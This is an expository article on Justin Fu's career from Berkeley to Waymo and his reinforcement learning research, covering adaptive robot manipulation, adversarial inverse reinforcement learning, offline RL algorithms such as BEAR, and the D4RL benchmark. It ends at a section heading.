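# Justin Fu: from reinforcement learning research at Berkeley to autonomous driving at Waymo

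## Education, career and the ideas behind the work

Justin Fu is a machine learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Fu studied at the University of California, Berkeley, completed a PhD there under the roboticist Sergey Levine, and then joined Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Two of Fu's Berkeley projects have become standard references in their areas. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a method for working out what a demonstrator was trying to achieve, and D4RL is a collection of datasets for comparing algorithms that learn from recorded experience. Fu's later work at Waymo concerns driving policies and the simulated traffic used to test them.

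The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Justin Fu*, lists seventeen conference papers and one journal article up to 2023. All eighteen have co-authors, and Levine is a co-author of fifteen. The titles are all technical and none is about AI risk or governance, but several concern how to tell a machine what its designers want, a problem that AI safety researchers also work on.

The dates of Fu's career come from the affiliations on the papers. The earliest paper, *One-Shot Learning of Manipulation Skills with Online Dynamics Adaptation* (Fu, Levine and Abbeel, 2015), came out of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, where Pieter Abbeel also worked on robot learning. During an internship at Google AI Research, Fu studied how to turn spoken-style commands into goals for a household robot, which led to *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues,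 2019). Fu's ties with Google continued well after the internship. George Tucker, a Google researcher, co-wrote several of the papers on learning from recorded data between 2019 and 2021, including D4RL, and is also a co-author on the driving papers.

Fu still had a Berkeley address on Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which had three DeepMind co-authors and was submitted to the journal in December 2020. Fu's address on Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Imitation Is Not Enough*, is Waymo Research, so Fu probably moved in 2021 or 2022. At Waymo, Fu was one of four equal contributors to the driving simulator described in Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), *Waymax*. Fu was still at Waymo in September 2024, as last author on Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous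 Driving*.

### The basic ideas, with a ring and a peg

Suppose a robot arm has to place a wooden ring over a peg. Many times a second, a controller reads the arm's *state* (such as its joint angles and speeds) and sends torques to the motors. Those torques are the *action*, and the rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*. The *dynamics* govern how the arm and ring then move from one state to the next. An engineer can usually model the arm quite well, but the contact between ring and peg is much harder to model, because a difference of a millimetre determines whether the ring slides down or jams.

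A *reward function* defines the task by scoring states or actions. For example, it might give a higher score the closer the ring is to its final position. Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected value of this sum if the arm takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Pushing down hard on a tilted ring may earn a good immediate reward because the ring gets closer to the table, but still have a low Q-value because the ring is about to jam. Many algorithms learn Q from single steps instead of whole attempts. Q(s, a) should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value at the next step, so these algorithms adjust their estimate until the two sides agree.

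RL methods differ in how they handle the dynamics. Model-free methods improve the policy directly from experience, without representing the dynamics. Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and then plan with those predictions, which generally takes fewer attempts but fails if the predictions are bad.

Both kinds need a reward, and writing one is often hard. If a person can guide the arm through the task a few times, *imitation learning* can avoid this difficulty by training the policy to copy the demonstrations. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. If the arm drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, it reaches states that no demonstration covers, where the policy chooses badly and the arm drifts further. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states in use is a case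 of *distribution shift*. In *closed-loop training*, the policy's own actions determine the states it sees next, so it practises recovering from its own errors.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead uses the same demonstrations to infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing. An RL algorithm can then train a policy on that reward. This extra step helps if conditions change. If the peg moves to the other end of the table, the copied torques are useless, but a reward for having the ring on the peg still describes the task. Fu and colleagues made this argument for household robots in the Google paper, noting that a detector for fruit bowls can serve as the reward for "go to the fruit bowl" in any house, even though the route is different in each one.

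*Offline RL* trains a policy on a fixed log of past attempts, good and bad, without collecting new ones. Unlike a cloned policy, an offline RL policy can in principle improve on its data by combining the good parts of several mediocre attempts. However, the learned Q-function may rate an action that isn't in the log far too highly, and since the arm never gets to try that action during training, nothing corrects the mistake.

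### One-shot manipulation

The 2015 paper uses model-based RL to tackle an unusually hard problem, getting a robot to succeed at a new task on its first attempt. One attempt provides far too little data to learn an accurate model of contact between objects. Fu, Levine and Abbeel therefore used a rough model learned from other tasks, which the robot corrects as it goes. The correction only has to hold near the arm's current position for the next fraction of a second, and a linear formula is often accurate enough for that.

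The rough model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 60 and 40 units. It predicts accelerations from the current state and torques, then uses them to predict the next state. The training data for the physical experiments was 6.6 hours of recordings of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, doing several assembly tasks and moving randomly in free space. Before each test, the team removed the recordings of that task and trained the model on the rest.

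The choice of inputs to the network mattered a good deal. The state describes the robot but not the objects around it, so the same arm position may be in free space in one task and against a solid surface in another. A network given only the current state and torques tended to treat any stop as a collision with something immovable. The team's second version also received the previous state and torques, so it could detect contact by comparing the force the motors had just applied with the acceleration that followed.

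During the attempt, the controller runs through the same cycle twenty times a second:

1. It reads the state, 32 numbers that give the joint angles, the position of the gripper and the velocities of both.
2. It updates a running mean and covariance of recent transitions, each made up of a state, the torques applied and the state that followed. Older transitions gradually lose weight.
3. It approximates the neural network by a straight-line function around the current point, which yields a second mean and covariance, the prior.
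4. It blends the two and reads off a linear model of the form x′ = Ax + Bu + c, where x is the state, u the torques and x′ the next state.
5. It plans 15 steps ahead with this model, applies the first action and starts again.

The blend in step 4 depends on which source has just been more accurate. The controller predicts the latest state once from the recent data and once from the prior, then divides the first squared error by the second to get a ratio ρ. The weight on recent data is proportional to 1/ρ. If the network has just predicted badly, say because the ring has hit something unfamiliar, ρ falls and recent data counts for more. The controller also forgets more slowly in that case, because the estimate from recent data needs more samples when it carries more weight.

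The planner in step 5 is the iterative linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation to the cost (a reward with the sign reversed), the Q-function is quadratic, and the planner can compute the best action exactly by working backwards from the end of the 0.75-second horizon. The team set the discount γ to 0.95 instead of the usual 1, reasoning that predictions from a doubtful model get worse the further ahead they reach. The controller also adds a little random noise to each action, with more in directions where the Q-function is flat and a deviation matters little. This helps when a peg jams, because repeating the same push achieves nothing, while wiggling the peg gives the model new information about the contact.

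The cost function added a penalty on large torques to wd² + v log(d² + α), where d is the distance between the gripper's pose and the target pose. The squared term drives the arm toward the target when it is far away. The logarithmic term is steep close to the target, so closing the last few millimetres still lowers the cost noticeably, which is necessary for tasks like putting a nail into its hole.

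The simulated tests used four tasks, two of inserting pegs and two of stacking a piece over a peg, with 25 attempts per method. On the real robot, the main comparison used three tasks with five attempts each: pushing a toy nail into a tool bench, doing the same against a high-friction surface, and placing a ring on a tight peg.

| Method | Simulation (of 100) | Real robot (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prior, with adaptation | 43 | 6 |
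| Mixture-of-Gaussians prior, with adaptation | 59 | 3 |
| Network with previous step, no adaptation | 40 | 10 |
| Network without previous step, with adaptation | 56 | 7 |
| Network with previous step, with adaptation (full method) | 75 | 13 |

The full method also stacked toy blocks and assembled gears in four of five attempts each, and put together a toy airplane and a toy car in three of five each, for 14 successes in 20 attempts. Its weakest result was inserting a cross-shaped peg in simulation, where it succeeded 11 times out of 25.

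The simulated results are good evidence that adaptation helps, since it took the same network from 40 successes to 75. The evidence from the real robot is weaker. The difference between thirteen and ten successes in fifteen attempts could easily be luck, and the other methods rank differently in the two columns, with the mixture prior second in simulation and last on the robot. Gaussian processes, a statistical model then popular for learning dynamics from little data, did worse still on the robot, with one success in fifteen with adaptation and none without. They were at a disadvantage, though, because the team had to cut their training set to about 10,000 points to keep them fast enough for real-time control. The method is also "one-shot" only in a qualified sense, since the single attempt relies on hours of earlier practice by the same robot at broadly similar tasks.

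Another test moved the robot's target. With an error of half a centimetre, the full method succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts across three tasks, and the same network without adaptation succeeded in 10. At one and a half centimetres, each succeeded once. This is roughly what one would expect, because refitting the dynamics updates the robot's model of how objects respond to the arm but does not correct an error in the target.

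## Inferring rewards from demonstrations, instructions and examples of success

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward by hand. Some goals, such as socially acceptable behaviour, are hard to express as a formula, and a simple formula can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up can score well by dropping the dirt and picking it up again. Fu developed a method called AIRL to address this problem with Levine and Katie Luo, who was in the same Berkeley department.

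### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. AIRL rules out such cases by assuming that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's Q-value. Good actions are then likely and costly mistakes are rare, whereas a reward of zero would predict random behaviour. (The Q-values here include a bonus for unpredictability, which barely changes the numbers below.)

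A second ambiguity survives this assumption. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward without changing the best policy:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum over a whole attempt, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Researchers call adding these terms *reward shaping*, and designers often use it deliberately to speed up learning.

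Shaping becomes a problem if the dynamics change. Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, where action a leads to s₁ and action b leads to s₂. It collects 10 in s₁ or 0 in s₂, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the best achievable value is 9 from s₀, 10 from s₁ and 0 from s₂. Using these values as Φ gives the following shaped reward:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| a in s₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
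| b in s₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Last step, from s₁ | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Last step, from s₂ | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both rewards favour a, so the algorithm cannot use demonstrations to tell them apart. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to s₂ and b to s₁, the true reward favours b, because it is given for reaching s₁. But if the algorithm has stored the shaped reward as a score for each state and action, a still scores 0 and b still scores −9. A new agent trained on these scores picks a and ends up in s₂, where it gets no true reward.

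### How AIRL works

AIRL trains two models against each other, as in a generative adversarial network. A policy tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a classifier called the *discriminator* tries to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 2016 that judged whole attempts at once. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, under the name GAN-GCL, it failed on all but the simplest of their imitation tasks because the discriminator overfitted. AIRL therefore judges one step at a time, with a discriminator of the form

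D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned score and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s. A value of D near 1 means that the step probably came from a demonstration. The formula includes π because some actions are common in the policy's data simply because the policy currently favours them.

Training repeats four steps:

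1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D rises on the demonstrator's steps and falls on the policy's.
3. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any RL algorithm.

The −log π(a|s) term rewards the policy for staying unpredictable, consistent with the assumption about the demonstrator. If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator can only guess, so D is ½ everywhere. D equals ½ when exp(f) = π(a|s), or f = log π(a|s).

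This quantity is the *advantage*, the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state. In the example above, it is about 0 for a and −9 for b, the same as the shaped reward that failed after the swap. An unrestricted f is therefore good enough to copy the demonstrator but may be useless once the dynamics change.

The solution that Fu and colleagues adopted was to restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

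and to keep only g after training. The function h is there to absorb the shaping. In the example, g(s₀) is the same for both actions, so the gap of 9 between a and b has to come from γh(s₁) − γh(s₂), which means that h(s₁) exceeds h(s₂) by 10. In s₁ and s₂ the agent has no choice to make, so f is 0 in both, and g(s₁) must also exceed g(s₂) by 10. An agent trained on g after the swap will choose b.

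### When the guarantee holds

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if training reaches its optimum and three further conditions hold. One is that the true reward depends only on the state, which excludes any penalty for effort, such as the torque penalty in the 2015 manipulation work. They supported this restriction by also proving that a reward which gives the right policy under all possible dynamics can only depend on the state.

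The dynamics must also be deterministic and *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. A chequerboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square every turn fails this test, because no square leads to both a white square and a black one. AIRL could then add one amount to the reward of all the white squares and a different amount to the black ones without changing how well the reward fits the demonstrations. If the agent later became able to stand still, it might stay on a square of the colour given the larger amount. Letting the agent stand still during the demonstrations would link the white squares to the black ones.

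In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) found that the proof needs all of these conditions. Determinism is probably the most restrictive in practice. If an action sometimes leads to s₁ and sometimes to s₂, h(s′) varies between attempts, while log π(a|s) is a single number, so in general no choice of g and h fits exactly. Fu and colleagues had noted that in random environments f is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage. One later variant replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. Kang showed that this removes the mismatch but leaves the reward ambiguous unless the transitions are varied enough to determine h.

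Kang also pointed out that the optimal f contains only the log-probabilities of the demonstrator's choices, which economists have estimated directly since the early 1990s. The adversarial training therefore adds no information about the reward beyond these probabilities, and inferring the reward from choices depends entirely on the assumptions. Economists usually assume instead that the reward of one action in each state is already known, such as replacing the engine in a classic study of bus maintenance. This approach also works for rewards that depend on actions, provided that one action's reward is known in each state.

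A finite set of demonstrations adds another difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when observing two experts in different dynamics yields a transferable reward. They showed that conditions which suffice when the expert's full policy is known don't guarantee transfer from demonstrations alone. The example with s₀ suggests why. The demonstrator there would choose b about once in 8,000 attempts, so fifty demonstrations would almost certainly all show a and would fit a reward of 20 in s₁ about as well as a reward of 10.

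### The maze and the ant

To test the method, Fu and colleagues trained expert policies on a known reward, then gave the IRL algorithms only the experts' demonstrations. The first tests used random environments with 16 states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g could depend only on the state, but found a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action.

In the main tests, the team changed the environment after the algorithm had learned its reward, then trained a new policy on that reward. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during the demonstrations and round the right side in the test. In the second, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the team then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For comparison, they transferred a policy learned by GAIL (generative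 adversarial imitation learning) to the changed environments. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had introduced GAIL in 2016 to copy behaviour without recovering a reward. The scores are means of five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, reward from state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward from state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
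| AIRL, reward from state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, moved over unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| RL on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL performed almost as well as training on the true reward. On the ant, it reached about 41% of the true-reward score, while no other method that learned from demonstrations got the ant to move forward. The ant trained with state-only AIRL turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that does not appear in the demonstrations.

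The table does not give the spread between runs, but the gaps are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. A better reason for caution is that both tasks suit the method. Their goals concern where the agent is or how it moves, and the team made g a linear function of its inputs, which limits how complicated a wrong answer can be. Linearity alone does not explain the success, since the state-action version was also linear and failed.

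AIRL had no clear advantage over GAIL when the environment stayed the same. Given 50 demonstrations on each of four standard control tasks, each method did better on two. AIRL scored 1,839.8 to GAIL's 1,642.8 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but 1,238.6 to GAIL's 1,358.7 on the intact ant. The result was still useful because many researchers had thought that inferring a reward first was less efficient than copying the demonstrations directly. However, these scores come from the state-action version of AIRL, which had failed both transfer tests. The state-only version scored 891.9 on Half-Cheetah, so the restriction that makes transfer possible can reduce performance substantially when transfer isn't needed.

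### Later tests of the learned rewards

AIRL remains the standard example of a portable learned reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the disabled ant to illustrate this portability, but warns that the guarantee is restricted. Experiments by other teams have been less favourable to AIRL.

The first problem was scaling AIRL to images. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried this in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* by giving it convolutional networks. An Atari game has 28,224 input values per state, while even a difficult simulated humanoid has 376. This basic version never beat random play on Atari. The team then gave the discriminator more data, kept the scale of the reward steady and compressed the images before they reached the reward network. With eight demonstrations per game, the best variants came close to the expert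 on Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. On the racing game Enduro, they scored some points, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more, because they had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other vehicles.

Tucker and colleagues scored the policy that had trained alongside the reward, so the failures they reported concern the training process, not transfer. That policy can also look good when the reward is poor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch. On Half-Cheetah, giving the original agent more training between rounds of feedback improved its own score but made the new agents worse, probably because the feedback increasingly compared one good behaviour with another, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained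 agent.

McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences between pairs of clips, so their results are not direct evidence against AIRL. But AIRL has a similar weakness, because late in training its discriminator mostly compares the expert with a policy that is already close to expert. Fu and colleagues warn in their appendix that the final reward can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies. They also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations to reduce this effect.

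Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the retraining test on AIRL itself. On a normalised scale where 1 seems to mark the expert's level, AIRL's policies and rewards scored as follows:

| Task | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same environment | New policy, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
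| Half-Cheetah | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 with wind, −0.10 with Mars gravity |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

The drop from the first column to the second is the most damaging result. Shaping can't fully explain it, because a shaped reward still has the right optimal policy as long as the dynamics stay the same, although it can affect how fast an agent learns. Diwan and colleagues attribute the drop to adversarial training itself. They argue that the discriminator only provides corrections for the current policy, and that these local corrections need not add up to a reward that works from every starting point. Their method updates the reward and the policy together in small steps that keep the policy optimal for the reward. It scored 0.63 when retrained on the ant and 0.89 on the disabled ant.

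These comparisons come from a team promoting a rival method, and some of the AIRL figures are very noisy. The maze transfer score of 0.06, for example, has a reported spread of 0.64. The disabled-ant score of 0.42 is close to the original experiment's 41%, so that result seems to have been replicated, unlike the near-perfect maze result.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) defended AIRL's framework and attributed poor transfer to noisy RL algorithms. They proposed replacing decomposability with the weaker condition that the matrix P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. They showed that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition.

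But the condition looks too weak. An agent that moves back and forth between two rooms regardless of its actions satisfies the condition, since P − I has rank 1, yet it would behave the same way under any reward. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem and may still be sound. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's data, then training the new agent with one that reuses old data, and they report that this gives much better transfer.

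*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tests AIRL outside robotics, on route choice in Arctic shipping, with mixed results. New agents trained on a frozen, nonlinear AIRL reward reached 59.1% of goals held out from training, against 8.9% for random movement. The original form of AIRL, with its separate state-only term g, transferred best, at 0.809, which supports the central idea of the 2017 work. But complete routes computed from the nonlinear reward were 12 to 14 times the correct length, so a reward can evidently be good enough to get a ship to port while missing most of what the captain cared about on the way. An older maximum-entropy method produced far more realistic routes.

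### Rewards from examples of success and from instructions

AIRL needs full demonstrations, which may be difficult or impossible to collect. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that needs only examples of the desired outcome. For the ring and peg, these could be photographs of the ring in place. VICE treats success as an event and trains the agent to maximise the probability that it happens at some point, rather than the sum of rewards over time. The main result was that VICE could learn continuous control tasks from such examples, including tasks where the agent sees only images and a hand-written reward would be difficult or impossible to specify. However, examples of the outcome don't show which ways of reaching it are acceptable. For instance, a photograph of the ring on the peg doesn't show whether the robot knocked over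 a glass on the way.

The household-robot project *From Language to Goals* used instructions. Fu and colleagues used IRL on demonstrations to train a deep neural network to turn a command into a reward function, a method they called language-conditioned reward learning. In realistic visual environments with natural-language commands, the learned rewards carried over to new tasks and surroundings, while a policy trained to act directly on the commands performed poorly. AIRL had shown the same advantage in the maze, but here the command selected the goal. With ordinary RL, though, the robot needs further trial and error in each new house.

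## Learning from data already collected

Outside a simulator, trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In *D4RL*, a single-author post on Berkeley's AI research blog, Fu (2020) argued that it would be "unreasonable" to let an RL agent explore and make mistakes while driving a car or treating hospital patients. Fu proposed learning from the large datasets that already exist in such fields.

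Fu worked on this problem, offline RL, mainly with Aviral Kumar at Berkeley and George Tucker and Ofir Nachum at Google. In 2020, Kumar, Tucker, Levine and Fu wrote a tutorial on it.

### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

Q-learning adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but many of the actions a′ may not appear in it. For those actions the network's output is pure extrapolation.

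Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel when the algorithm takes the maximum. If ten unlogged actions are all worth 0, and the network rates five of them at +1 and five at −1, the average estimate is correct but the maximum is +1.

The error can then build up. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for holding a ring in place, and the log contains only the action "hold", which leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 0.9, holding is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the network always rates another action, "slam", 2 higher than "hold". The target for "hold" becomes 1 + 0.9 × (Q + 2), where Q is the current estimate for "hold". Starting from the correct value of 10, the estimate rises to 11.8, 13.4 and 14.9, and settles at 28. Because the log has no data on "slam" to correct its rating, now 30, the policy prefers it even if slamming knocks the ring off and earns nothing.

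Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the failure on Half-Cheetah in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, on recordings of an expert. The resulting policy earned negative returns while its Q-values became very large. More recordings did not help, presumably because the expert's data still lacked the bad actions whose values the network overestimated.

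### Separating the sources of error

Q-learning with neural networks can go wrong in several other ways, and in an ordinary experiment they all occur together. Earlier in 2019, Fu, Kumar and colleagues separated them in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, using what they called unit tests. They chose eight problems, including grid mazes and a simplified pendulum, that were small enough for a computer to calculate the true Q-function. They began with a version of Q-learning that used the true dynamics and updated the value of every state and action exactly, then replaced the exact parts with approximations one at a time.

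| Possible source of error | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network | Exact updates with networks of different sizes | Small networks fell well short of the best Q-function they could represent; large ones largely avoided this |
| Too few samples | Different amounts of data and training | Overfitting clearly reduced performance |
| Moving targets | Slower changes to the target values | Little benefit, except for the smallest networks |
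| Changes in the training distribution | Size of the change between updates, compared with returns | Very little correlation |
| Choice of training distribution | Different weights on states and actions | Broad coverage worked best |

Fu and Kumar's team advised using a large network despite the overfitting, and limiting the number of training steps per sample. They also designed a weighting method that emphasises transitions with large errors while keeping coverage broad. On the small problems, where a score of 1 is the expert's level, the method scored 0.48, compared with 0.23 without reweighting. Prioritised replay, an existing method, scored 0.49 on the same problems, but the new method did better on simulated robots.

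The Q-values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments, which seems to conflict with the Half-Cheetah failure. The difference is probably due to coverage, since the exact tests only changed how much weight each state and action received, whereas a fixed log may leave out some states and actions.

An appendix to the same paper illustrates the danger with a textbook example. A model with one parameter, w, gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If the data contains only the step from state 1 to state 2, each update replaces w with 2γw, so at γ = 0.9, w grows by 80% each time. Adding data on what happens after state 2 can prevent this growth.

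### BEAR

Kumar, Fu and their colleagues proposed an algorithm called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), which restricts the policy to actions that the data supports. Kumar and Fu contributed equally. An earlier algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), also kept the policy close to the data, but the BEAR team thought its constraint was too strict.

Suppose the logged action in some state is "push" 90% of the time, "wiggle" 10% of the time and never "slam", and that wiggling works best. A policy that has to match these proportions will mostly push. BEAR only requires the policy to choose actions that occur in the data, so the policy can wiggle every time but cannot slam. Formally, if β is the policy that produced the data, BEAR allows any policy π with π(a|s) = 0 wherever β(a|s) is below a threshold ε.

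The team proved that, after many updates, the expected error in the policy's value is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [Cδ + ((1 − γ)/γ)α]

Here δ reflects the error made in each update, C measures how far the allowed policies can depart from the data, and α measures the loss from excluding better policies. Allowing more policies raises C but lowers α. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound is more useful for showing this trade-off than for predicting actual errors.

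In practice β is unknown, so BEAR works from samples:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the log.
2. At each next state, sample several actions from the current policy and score them with several Q-functions, using a weighted mix of the lowest and highest estimates. The best score goes into the target.
3. Fit each Q-function to the targets.
4. Change the policy to favour actions whose lowest Q-estimate is high, while keeping its sampled actions close to the logged ones.

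Step 4 measures closeness by *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar samples are within each of two sets with how similar they are between the sets. In simulations with few samples, the team found that this measure depended mostly on which actions occurred and much less on how often. This is an empirical approximation, and the team left a theoretically sound method for high-dimensional actions to future work.

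The main test used a million transitions from a partly trained policy for each simulated robot. Averaged over five runs, BEAR consistently beat both BCQ and ordinary RL by large margins. Ordinary RL often did well on data from random actions but failed on expert data. This supports the diagnosis, since random data covers every action and expert data covers few. BCQ showed the opposite pattern, and only BEAR learned from both kinds. However, BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs, which is a problem offline because nobody can test the policy to decide when to stop.

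### D4RL

Like most earlier work, BEAR was tested on data from RL agents, but real logs also come from people, hand-written controllers and mixtures of sources. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) argued that the usual tests could therefore give a misleading sense of progress. It cited an earlier study by Yifan Wu, Tucker and Nachum, in which the existing datasets could not distinguish simple baselines from newer algorithms. Researchers also tuned their algorithms by running policies in the simulator, which a real offline problem would not allow, and had no common evaluation procedure.

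D4RL, short for Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning, contains 42 tasks in seven domains. Each task has a fixed dataset for training and a simulator for the final test.

| Domain | Task | Source of the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a goal | Planner heading for random goals | 3 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal | Planner with a trained walking policy | 6 |
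| Gym-MuJoCo | Make simulated robots run | Random, partly trained and expert policies | 12 |
| Adroit | Use a robotic hand on a pen, door, hammer or ball | People, imitation policies and RL experts | 12 |
| FrankaKitchen | Put kitchen objects into a target arrangement | People | 3 |
| Flow | Control cars to improve traffic flow | Model of human driving, or random actions | 4 |
| CARLA | Drive using camera images | Hand-written controllers | 2 |

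The team chose these datasets for properties that make offline learning difficult. One is *narrow* data, which covers few of the possible actions. Fu gave a medical example in the blog post. If doctors treat only very sick patients, many of whom die, and send mildly sick ones home, a naive algorithm may conclude that treatment kills. The log contains no untreated very sick patients, whose outcomes would show the benefit of treatment.

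*Undirected* data comes from behaviour aimed at other goals. Fu's example is an agent that has to get from A to C but has seen only one path from A to B and another from B to C. Q-learning can in principle join the two paths, because the reward at C raises the value of steps leading out of B, which raises the value of steps from A to B. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so at B it copies the actions logged there. The hardest kitchen dataset requires joining partial paths in this way, since none of its demonstrations completes the whole task.

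*Suboptimal* data comes from mediocre policies, which an algorithm should improve on. Other data comes from policies that the learner *cannot represent*. For example, the maze planner tracks which waypoints it has passed, so it may act differently at the same position on two visits. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce this behavior, and estimates of the planner's action probabilities will be biased.

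To make tasks comparable, D4RL reports a normalised score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are normalized so that random actions get 0 and a reference expert gets 100. On Half-Cheetah, random actions earn a return of about −280 and the expert earns 12,135, so a return of 5,232 becomes 44.4. The reference expert varies by domain, and algorithms can score above 100. In Flow, where the reference is a hand-designed controller, one algorithm reached 196.

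The following selection shows average scores over three runs. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, holds down the estimated values of actions outside the data.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | SAC on the log | BEAR | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, partly trained | 36.1 | −4.3 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, half expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 53.4 | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| AntMaze, small | 65.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 74.0 |
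| AntMaze, medium ("play") | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large ("play") | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Pen, human data | 34.4 | 6.3 | −1.0 | 68.9 | 37.5 |
| Moving a ball, human data | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen, no complete demonstration | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.2 | 8.1 | 51.0 |
| CARLA, lane following | 31.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 20.9 |
| CARLA, town | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.7 | 1.9 | −2.6 |

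Ordinary SAC failed on nearly all of these, as the earlier analysis would predict. BEAR, which four of D4RL's five authors had developed, did reasonably well on the running tasks but made no progress in the two larger mazes. Only CQL made real progress in the medium maze. Copying was a close second to CQL in the kitchen and the best method for lane following, where the extra complexity of the other algorithms brought little or no benefit.

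Low scores might mean that a task is impossible. To check this, the team plotted the recorded paths in the large maze and the CARLA town, and found that the paths covered each corridor and lane several times. Poor tuning could also explain the low scores, since the team mostly used default settings. They recommended tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others, for instance tuning on the pen and door tasks and testing on the hammer and ball tasks.

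### Estimating a policy's value without running it

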